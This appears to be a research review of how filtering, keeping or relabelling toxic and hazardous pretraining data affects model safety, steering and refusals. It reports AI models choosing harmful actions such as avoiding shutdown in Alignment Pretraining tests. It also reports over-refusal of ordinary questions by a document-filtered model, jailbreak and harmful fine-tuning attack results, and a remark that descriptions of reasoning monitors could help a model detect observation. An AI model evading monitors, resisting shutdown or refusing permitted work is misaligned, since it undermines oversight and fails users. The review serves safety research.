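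Some overlap is unavoidable when N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M:

largest E_i ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the bound is √(8 / 44), or 0.43. A single feature's entanglement can be below the bound if others are above it. For example, three directions in a plane can all be 60 degrees apart, with an entanglement of 0.5 each. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94.

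The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model with four layers and four-dimensional activations. Its training data came from three generators that each produced four distinct sequences. They varied how much data one generator contributed and trained ten models on each mixture. When that generator contributed little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. This supports the hypothesis for meaningless sequences in a model with very few dimensions, but provides little evidence about how a large model represents toxicity.

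### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, the researchers used the design of Olmo-1B, an openly documented language model. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training two models on each mixture. The total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. (These totals imply that the highest share was closer to 22%.)

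Because the amount of C4 was constant, the toxic posts did not displace any clean text, but the models with more 4chan data trained for longer. The researchers therefore compared MMLU scores after equal numbers of training tokens. Accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.1% with 10%, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The average over eight other tests was 51% or 52% for every mixture. The MMLU scores are only a little above guessing, and differences this small could be due to chance. The results show no large loss of general ability, but they are weak evidence of a gain.

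The models also got steadily better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose, which fits the earlier finding that filtering weakens this ability. The test used ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups.

To test whether the models represented toxicity more clearly, the researchers fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Each probe had to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements using only that head's activations. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the C4 model. The gain was small, but the number of very accurate heads grew more noticeably, and the steering method uses only the most accurate ones. The comparison covers one pair of models, so the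 interval doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The researchers separately listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 of them were toxic for the C4 model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan data. The C4 model's list also includes "Gay", and the other model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews". Steering away from these directions might therefore suppress harmless mentions of minorities, as biased toxicity filters do, but the researchers did not test this.

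### How the steering works

The steering method, inference-time intervention, leaves the model's weights unchanged and acts while the model generates text:

1. The researchers fit a probe to each attention head, which gives a direction separating toxic from harmless text.
2. They select the 30 heads whose probes are most accurate.
3. At each new token, they shift the activations of those heads away from the toxic side.

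If x is a head's activation and u is a step in the toxic direction, the shifted activation is

x′ = x − αu

where α is the steering strength. They used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong.

The table shows results for the C4 model and the model trained on the mixture with 10% 4chan data. Perspective API, the classifier that Longpre and colleagues also used, scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100. The prompts were 3,000 items from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences chosen because they tend to elicit toxic continuations. The last column gives the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, as a measure of how much steering reduces the models' general ability.

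| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

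Without steering, the 4chan data made the model considerably more toxic, especially on RealToxicityPrompts. With steering, it made the model less toxic. Among the mixtures tested, the one with 10% 4chan data gave the least toxic output on ToxiGen. Toxicity rose again with more 4chan data, but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

### Comparing models at the same loss

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength can be misleading, because strong steering damages the 4chan model much more. Its loss rises from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it assigns to the correct token falls by about 46%. A model this damaged may score low on toxicity partly because it writes poor text.

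Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. The C4 model with strong steering scores 19.82 on ToxiGen at a loss of 2.88, while the 4chan model with medium steering scores 8.19 at a loss of 2.85. On this test, the 4chan data improves the trade-off between toxicity and general ability.

The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, and at this level of loss it nearly disappears. The 4chan model scores 14.28 and the C4 model 13.33. Linear interpolation between the C4 model's medium and strong settings gives a score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, nearly the same as the 4chan model's. Under lighter steering, the 4chan model is still ahead. It scores 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, compared with about 23.9 for the C4 model by the same interpolation.

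The difference between the tests may arise partly because the researchers fitted their probes to ToxiGen. If the steering directions came from those probes, they would suit ToxiGen prompts particularly well. Both models would benefit, but the one that represents this kind of text more clearly would probably benefit more. RealToxicityPrompts is therefore the better guide to how the steering works on unfamiliar text.

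### Prompts and further training

The researchers also tried detoxifying the models without the probes, including with a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased output. The prompt lowered the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 24.84, but hardly changed the C4 model's, from 31.15 to 31.00. Neither model's loss rose by more than 0.02.

They also post-trained the models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used general instructions and answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, used pairs from a general-purpose dataset. The table shows toxicity scores after this training.

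| Share of 4chan data | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model with 10% 4chan data scored less than two points lower on ToxiGen than the C4 model, a difference that could be due to chance with so few training runs. After DPO, it scored 11 points lower on ToxiGen and 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, and its loss was only 0.02 higher than the C4 model's.

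The DPO result is arguably stronger evidence than the steering result, because it doesn't rely on ToxiGen probes and the gain is larger on the less favourable test. It is also more relevant to current practice, since many developers use some form of preference training. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark in which steering did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning.

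### Is less entanglement the reason?

The steering results only partly fit the entanglement explanation. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the 4chan model, the same amount of steering should have damaged its general ability less. Instead, medium steering raised the loss by 0.23 in the 4chan model and 0.12 in the C4 model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28. The 4chan model had a better trade-off because steering reduced its toxicity much more at each strength. This isn't a clean test, because the same nominal strength may not steer both models by the same amount. The researchers also measured entanglement only in the tiny model, so we don't know whether it fell in the larger ones.

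Other work supports the more modest explanation that more examples give a model a clearer representation, which is easier to steer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent a factual relation, such as the one between countries and capitals, more linearly when the related terms occur together more often in pretraining. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the largest effect of steering tended to be greater for concepts that a linear method could read more easily from the activations, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models across 24 families of concepts.

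*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 36 datasets of model behaviour. Steering worked better and backfired on fewer examples when activations for the two kinds of behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction. All these results are correlations, and none of the three studies tests whether adding toxic text improves detoxification.

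*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, in artificial data with overlapping features, separability was strongly related to how closely the estimated direction matched the true one, and only weakly related to how sparse the overlap was. The 4chan data may therefore have helped mainly by letting the probes find the toxicity direction more accurately. That would not explain the gains from prompting and DPO, which don't use probes.

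Another possibility is that the models learned to recognise 4chan as a source. Castillo and colleagues describe a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit, which has to infer from the context which source it is reading:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

When a model is trained on a mixture of C4 and 4chan, a prompt asking for respectful text might work mostly by making the model less likely to produce 4chan-style posts. This would explain why the prompt had a large effect on the 4chan model and almost none on the C4 model, where the toxic text remaining in the training data comes from many kinds of pages. If so, the benefit would depend on the toxic text having a recognisable style, and would be smaller for toxic text scattered across ordinary websites. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

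### Adding toxic text or leaving it in

The experiment tested adding a large amount of concentrated toxic text to a clean corpus. Developers usually decide whether to remove toxic text that is already there, often in much smaller amounts, as in the version of C4 that Welbl and colleagues filtered. The smallest addition of 4chan data was 5%, which gave about half of the DPO gain on ToxiGen. The effect of 1% is unknown, and a developer who stops filtering an already mild corpus might end up near that level.

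*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) provides some evidence about naturally occurring toxic text, from very small models. In their training corpus, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them all significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the performance loss probably came from having less text. The reported comparison doesn't include detoxifying the models afterwards, so it doesn't contradict the 4chan result. It does show that keeping toxic text may leave a model more biased unless later training removes that bias.

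The benefit also depends on the developer controlling how people use the model. Without steering, the 4chan model scored 8 points higher than the C4 model on ToxiGen and 15 points higher on RealToxicityPrompts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out inference-time intervention, and further training can undo DPO. Removing these safeguards from the 4chan model may leave it more toxic than the C4 model would have been.

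The researchers tested the models against GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's weights to find text that makes it comply with harmful requests. Out of 200 requests, the attack succeeded on 80% with the C4 model and 82% with the 4chan model. With strong steering, these rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The 7.5-point difference between the steered models has a standard error of about 5 points if the two results are independent, so it could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more than the C4 model, so some attacks may have failed because the model could no longer write a useful answer.

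All the toxicity scores come from Perspective API, without human ratings. Welbl and colleagues found that this classifier can mistake harmless output from detoxified models for toxic output, so small differences between low scores may mean little. The classifier's bias may also favour a model that avoids mentioning minorities. The DPO gains are large, so neither problem is likely to explain the whole effect. Human ratings would show how much of the improvement readers would notice.

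### Unwanted text about AI in a larger model

Nobody appears to have directly replicated this result, either at a larger scale or with toxic text from other sources. The closest larger test is *Alignment Pretraining*, which used 6.9-billion-parameter models and text about AI systems instead of insults. Besides filtering such text, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems either misbehave or behave well. They then gave each model the same fine-tuning and DPO.

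The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the harmful action when given two options. For the scores after post-training, the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
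| Misbehaving AI added in roughly the last tenth | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Misbehaving AI added at the very end | 73.5 | 42.6 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |

The third row resembles the 4chan result. Adding bad examples throughout pretraining made the model worse at first but better than the unfiltered one after post-training. The researchers suggest the same mechanism may be responsible. The effect also appeared on questions for which they had generated no documents. On those questions, the rate after post-training was 14.5%, compared with 31.3% for the unfiltered model.

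The other rows limit what a developer can conclude from this. Filtering worked better than leaving the natural text in place, so keeping existing bad text was not enough to produce the benefit. Adding bad examples late made the final model worse than every alternative, which suggests that timing matters. Adding examples of good behaviour worked best.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers trained only one model for each mixture. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Averaging over both answer orders pulls its score towards 50%, which may have exaggerated its misbehaviour. The model in the third row became much better behaved early in the last tenth of pretraining, although the proportion of bad examples had not changed. The researchers could not explain this, so that model's low final score may have another cause.

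### Harmful text with commentary

Some developers may be able to teach a model about harmful behaviour without using large amounts of raw toxic text. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining versions of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters, each on 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One version used ordinary web text, and another used harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, together with critiques or revisions.

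After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two models refused harmful requests about equally often. General-purpose DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and 24.0 in the other, a difference of 8.2 points (standard deviation 0.9 over three runs). Text about how AI models ought to behave did little or nothing to limit the drop in refusals.

The harmful text with critiques helped only when it came last, whereas uncritical examples of misbehaving AI did the most damage when they came late. The critiques may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test the same harmful text without them. The protection almost disappeared when the added text was a few hundredths of a per cent of earlier training, so a developer with trillions of training tokens would probably need far more than 500 million tokens of this material.

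*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way were better at classifying text as safe or unsafe than models that had only the usual post-training. Castillo and colleagues give the model a separate input that describes the upcoming text during pretraining and lets a developer control the output later. They report that this input steers their 3-billion-parameter model more strongly than prompts or activation steering steer comparable open models.

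Labelling toxic text is a simpler version of the same idea, and Li and colleagues compared two such methods with their own. Adding a written label to each passage lowered the ToxiGen score to 18.99, with a loss of 2.73, but the RealToxicityPrompts score was still 30.09. The 4chan model with weak steering did better on both tests and had a lower loss.

Other researchers still try to keep toxic language out of the model. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimate which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppress their effect during training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes rewriting toxic passages before training. The researchers expect this to reduce the work of later alignment, but acknowledge that heavy rewriting can make text more formulaic and weaken sarcasm and emotional force.

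## Does the benefit of keeping bad data extend to hazardous knowledge?

The benefit probably doesn't extend to hazardous knowledge, though the evidence is thin. Keeping some harmful text in the pretraining data can make a model's behaviour easier to correct later, as the 4chan experiment suggested for insults. No published experiment appears to show a similar benefit from keeping weapons-related science. In the most direct test so far, a model that had learned very little medicine was easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered one. That test used a harmless subject and models with 1.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for dangerous subjects or much larger models.

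Some models trained without toxic or generally harmful text were harder to make safe. This seems to conflict with results from O'Brien and colleagues, whose models trained without biothreat-related text resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject.

The findings conflict partly because the biology experiments measured what a model knew, while the toxicity experiments measured how it behaved after safety training. The filtered biology models had no chat or refusal training, so their scores don't show whether filtering made them harder to control.

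### Filtering, rewriting and tagging harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, programming answers, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers rated each web document's potential harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They used the higher score, which favours recall over precision.

The researchers then tried several alternatives to simply removing the flagged documents:

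- For documents scored 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text to add context. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- For documents scored 4 or 5, it wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a related request and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles about the moral issues involved.
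- In a further version, they inserted a warning marker throughout harmful passages. When the model generates text, a search procedure can then discard the continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

The researchers then gave every model similar instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, each model rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested them again. Harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals.

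The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with after the maths training, and its average accuracy on nine general tests. Each row from the third onwards adds to the data in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6 | 43.5 |
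| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1 | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0 | 42.9 |

With the warning markers as well, the rate was about 8%.

Filtering alone therefore gave the worst result only after the maths training. Before that, safety training worked on the filtered model. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

The filtered and unfiltered models differ by only five percentage points. On a test of 500 requests, for example, the standard error of that difference would be about three points, without counting chance variation between training runs. The result is weak evidence that filtering made the model less safe, but better evidence that filtering did not make it much safer.

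The larger improvements don't show that a model needs to see the original harmful text, because refusal dialogues and moral lessons are a form of safety training, and these models received it earlier and in larger amounts. The timing does seem to matter. After the maths training, the model complied with about 30% of requests when the researchers had used the warning markers only in instruction tuning, and about 8% when they had used them from pretraining onwards.

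The general tests show almost no loss of capability from any of these methods. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on the safest documents risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but the average scores of their model trained this way and their unfiltered model differ by 0.1 points. The tests may be too hard to reveal a loss, since the unfiltered model scored 27.4% on MMLU, little better than guessing.

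### Attacks on the same models

O'Brien and colleagues tested the unfiltered and filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* against several attacks. In one, they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, a few-shot attack, they put several examples of compliance in the prompt before the actual request.

The filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and considerably more vulnerable to few-shot attacks. The models had similar general ability, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain this. The results support the view that filtering alone gives little protection against harmful compliance. However, they come from models that the original team had trained, so they are not an independent replication.

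A single score from an automated judge covered both whether a model tried to comply and whether its answer would have worked. Separate scores would be easier to interpret, because filtering might make a model less able to give useful instructions without making it any less likely to try.

Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful requests, did protect these models. A developer who mainly wants to prevent a behaviour may therefore gain more from better post-training than from a stricter filter.

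### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that keeping bad data can help with propensities but not with knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge here means precise facts, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure.

A model doesn't need rare facts to write an insult. The words and grammar appear throughout ordinary text, so it can learn most of what it needs even if a filter removes every openly abusive document. Fine-tuning then only has to change how the model uses abilities it already has. The same applies to complying with a harmful request, since a model can learn to follow instructions from harmless examples.

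Precise technical knowledge probably comes from a small number of documents. If a filter removes nearly all of them, the model may still attempt an answer, but it will probably get the details wrong. To restore the missing facts through fine-tuning, an attacker has to find them first. The WMDP Benchmark, which introduced a test of weapons-related knowledge, reports that its questions and datasets cost over $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless. A few thousand examples of a model complying with requests would probably cost much less to produce.

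Three other results fit this distinction:

- The filtered biology models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. Filtering had removed knowledge without removing the ability or tendency to use it, which circuit breaking helped to limit.
- Rathi and Radford compared their filtered medical models with one that had undergone unlearning, meaning further training intended to erase medical knowledge after pretraining. Restoring the lost performance took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after unlearning. After document-level filtering it took only 1.5 times as much, so the durability of a filter depends heavily on how much it misses.
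- Rewriting dangerous text has been less successful for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers with deliberately false details to the final phase of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on such papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

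None of these results tests the proposal directly. That would require pretraining one model with hazardous biology text and another without it, giving both the same safety training, and then attacking them. The proposal would be wrong about knowledge if the model pretrained on the hazardous text gave fewer correct hazardous answers under attack. It would be wrong about propensities if a model pretrained without abusive text stayed polite through thousands of steps of fine-tuning on such text.

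The proposal also combines how precise information is with how few documents contain it, and these properties don't always occur together. Knowledge of software vulnerabilities is precise, but ordinary programming text teaches much of the skill needed to exploit them. If filtering worked badly for this knowledge, precision alone would not explain why filtering succeeded in biology. Many harmful tasks also need both knowledge and a propensity, so a developer would have to measure the two separately.

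### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford came closer to a direct test by giving refusal training to models that had learned very little medicine. They began with their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had already received chat training. They then fine-tuned each model on two sets of questions:

1. For common health questions from HealthSearchQA, the training answer was a one-sentence refusal.
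2. For ordinary instructions from Alpaca, with medical questions removed, the training answer was a normal response.

A model that learned the intended rule would refuse new health questions and answer new ordinary ones. The researchers repeated the refusal training three times for each model and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals.

| Pretraining | New health questions | New ordinary questions |
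|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused at twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Document-level filtering | Refused only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Refused almost as often as health questions |

Token removal, which replaces medical words with a placeholder during pretraining, made the model easier to control on medicine, the subject it had not learned. This is the opposite of the result for toxic text. Loss masking had little effect either way, so the advantage is specific to token removal and does not extend to token-level filtering in general.

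Document-level filtering made the model harder to control. A chatbot that refuses ordinary requests almost as often as forbidden ones would be little use, and a test with only medical questions would not have revealed the problem. Developers who filter whole documents, as in the biothreat experiments, should also test refusals on harmless questions.

The unfiltered model can't have learned the rule well. It must have refused at most half of the health questions, even after training to refuse them, because twice its refusal rate can't exceed 100%. Longer or more varied refusal training might reduce the difference between the models, although the researchers found similar results when they trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence.

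The new questions also came from the same two sets as the training questions. The test doesn't show whether the refusals would hold up against a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around them) or after unrelated fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, harmless fine-tuning exposed the filtered model's weakness, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

When a refusal fails, an unfiltered model may give accurate medical information, whereas the filtered models often gave fluent but false answers. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A false answer about weapons might be less dangerous than a correct one, but a false medical answer could mislead a patient. Refusals therefore still matter when a model has little knowledge to reveal.

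### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Rathi and Radford also tested whether the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text. They fitted a linear probe to each model's activations on about 2 million labelled tokens. The filtered models were only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones. The gap was largest for small models trained with token-level filtering, and it shrank as model size increased.

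The researchers think refusal training succeeds because medical words are unfamiliar to a filtered model. They say toxic text lacks this signal.

This explanation fits the advantage of token removal, which hides medical words from the model completely. Loss masking leaves them visible as context, and document-level filtering leaves many of them in mostly harmless documents, so the words should be less unfamiliar under either method. The explanation doesn't fully explain why the document-filtered model refused so many ordinary questions, because a probe could identify medical text from that model's activations. The model apparently had the information that refusal training needed, but the training didn't use it well.

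If the explanation is right, a model that finds every medical term unfamiliar should also have trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. The researchers tested this with probes that had to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on this task, although they were nearly as good at separating medicine from everything else.

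In dual-use science, the most important distinctions are between harmless and harmful questions on the same subject. A developer might want a model to explain how a vaccine works but refuse to explain how to make a virus more transmissible. If a filter has removed most virology, both questions contain unfamiliar terms, and refusal training may lead the model to reject both. Filtering would then remove harmless knowledge and make it harder to train the model to answer harmless questions about the knowledge that remained.

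Rathi and Radford conclude that their filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several filtered subjects. Their main refusal test would not detect a model that also refuses harmless questions about related or unfamiliar subjects, because it compared health questions with ordinary instructions that were not about medicine. Questions about cell biology or veterinary science would be a harder test, as would questions containing unfamiliar words from a harmless subject, such as the names of obscure musical instruments. If a model also refused the questions about instruments, it would have learned to reject unfamiliar language instead of medicine.

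### Text about AI systems

Filtering can sometimes improve how a model tends to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing text about AI made a model choose harmful actions less often, though adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI worked much better. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000.

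The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI could either act as intended or take a harmful action, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many different goals. The researchers wrote no synthetic documents for 1,503 of the questions. On these, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 39.6% of the time, the filtered model 21.7%, and the model trained on the added good examples 5.9%. Combining filtering with the good examples lowered the rate to 4.0%, only 1.9 percentage points below the rate with the good examples alone.

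Post-training reduced the benefit of filtering but did not reverse it. On questions with matching synthetic documents, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one shrank from 13.8 points to between 4.1 and 9.6, depending on the instructions at the start of the prompt. The post-training data mainly covered misuse and toxicity, so post-training aimed at deception or power-seeking might have changed the comparison.

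These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that filtering helps with knowledge and not with propensities. One possible explanation is that a model answering as an AI assistant draws on descriptions of how AI systems behave, which a filter can remove because they come from an identifiable part of the training data. The words needed for an insult are spread much more widely through the data. If so, a filter's success may depend more on how concentrated the relevant text is than on whether it teaches facts or behaviour.

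Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns what the harmful choice looks like. The documents' success therefore doesn't mean that a model should see only good behaviour. They also closely resembled the test situations, with about 2,800 documents for each question they covered. Fictional stories about virtuous AI characters, which the researchers tried with filtered data, worked much less well.

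Both approaches had side effects. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy on a personality test. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, which moved its answers closer to random. After post-training, average accuracy on seven general tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered model and 45% for the model that saw good examples throughout pretraining. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

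Text about AI also contains knowledge that a developer may want to remove for other reasons. *Alignment Pretraining* cites detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is observing it. A developer could filter out those descriptions while keeping accounts of AI systems that consider harmful actions and reject them. Testing whether this filtering prevents a model from evading monitoring would require much more capable models than those in these experiments.

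## Can harmless knowledge be kept or given back without the hazardous capability?

Harmless knowledge can be partly kept or given back without the hazardous capability, at least in small experiments. A developer can confine hazardous knowledge to parameters that it later deletes, train a model to withhold hazardous answers, or suppress a subject on top of filtering it. A provider can also give trusted users the missing knowledge separately. Each approach can keep or restore some knowledge that a strict filter would remove, but each has drawbacks. Withholding answers and restricting access also depend on the provider controlling how people use the model, so they offer little protection once its weights are public.

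### Confining biology to removable parameters

Selective gradient masking is the method that Shilov and colleagues compared with filtering in their Wikipedia experiment. It trains on the target text instead of removing it, but reserves a small part of the model for what that text teaches. The Wikipedia model reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

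- On biology articles, the model used all its parameters to make predictions, but the resulting updates changed only the reserved ones.
- On a random 10% of the other articles, the model worked with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learned to do without them.
- On the remaining 90%, training proceeded normally and could change any parameter.

After training, the researchers deleted the biology knowledge by setting the reserved parameters to zero. The table compares the resulting compute penalties with those of the weak filter, which removes only biology articles, and the strict filter, which also removes articles on adjacent subjects.

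| Test subjects | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the penalty on general subjects is 6%, probably because of rounding.

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the adjacent subjects, but it damaged those subjects over five times as much as the weak filter did. A developer who is satisfied with the weak filter's effect on biology would therefore lose harmless knowledge by switching to masking. The model would also be worse at general subjects, where masking left it with the equivalent of 95% of the original compute, against 110% for the weak filter.

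Shilov and colleagues nevertheless report a better trade-off for masking than for either filter. Throughout training, the masked model was worse at biology than the filtered models were at the same loss on the adjacent subjects. This trade-off matters to a developer who wants a model to know as little biology as possible for a given level of medical knowledge, and who can train for longer.

### Why masking tolerates mislabelled text

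A filter has no effect on target text it misses, but masking can still limit what the model learns from that text. Once the labelled biology articles have trained the reserved parameters to handle biology, the model tends to process unlabelled biology passages with the same parameters and to update those most.

The researchers checked this with their models of English and Spanish children's stories, where Spanish was the language to be removed. They turned masking off and measured how strongly each story would change each part of the model, relative to the size of the parameters there. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved part, and English stories mainly changed the rest. But the unreserved parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained after deletion. The researchers suspect their direction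 also matters.

They also measured how much the model learned from missed text:

leakage = target tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / target tokens that the labels missed

In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition. With this method, leakage in the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, stayed at or below 2% even when the labels missed 40% of the Spanish text. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging for larger models, but the range tested is very small.

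Spanish is much easier to separate from English than hazardous virology is from harmless virology. The tendency that draws missed biology into the reserved parameters may also draw in harmless medicine and chemistry, which the model then loses when those parameters are deleted. This could explain part of the 38% penalty, although the researchers did not test it.

Masking is most useful when labels are poor. If the labels catch all the target text, filtering removes the target knowledge about as well and usually does less harm to everything else. With 1% of the Spanish text missed, the masked model finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had 80% of the way through. All these results are losses measured in very small models, and the researchers did not test whether masking preserves performance on practical tasks.

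### Teaching a model to withhold hazardous answers

Token inoculation keeps the hazardous knowledge and tries to control when the model uses it. Lee and colleagues applied it to models that had already completed pretraining and instruction training:

1. They continued pretraining on 5,000 of the papers behind WMDP-Bio and 10,000 general documents, with a special marker before each sentence that their method scored as hazardous.
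2. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed before the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary examples helped to preserve other abilities.

When people use the model, the provider leaves the marker out, and the model refuses hazardous questions by default. *Safety Pretraining* also labels harmful text with warning markers instead of removing it.

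The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after this training. The harmless questions come from MMLU's biology, virology and non-science subjects.

| Model | WMDP-Bio: before | WMDP-Bio: after | Harmless questions: before | Harmless questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 79.2 | 17.9 | 79.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.8 | 26.4 | 75.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 64.6 | 17.4 | 63.9 | 49.8 |
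| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.8 | 30.2 | 71.9 | 56.2 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 75.8 | 22.1 | 73.2 | 74.1 |

Some WMDP-Bio scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so they don't show that the model lacks the knowledge. In their abstract, Lee and colleagues report that the method retains 93% of the original MMLU performance across model sizes and families. The largest Qwen model did retain 93%, but the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model retained only 78%.

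Refusal training without the hazardous answers was much less selective. It reduced the largest Qwen model's score to 1.9% on WMDP-Bio, but also to 47.9% on harmless questions. That model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, compared with 33 after token inoculation.

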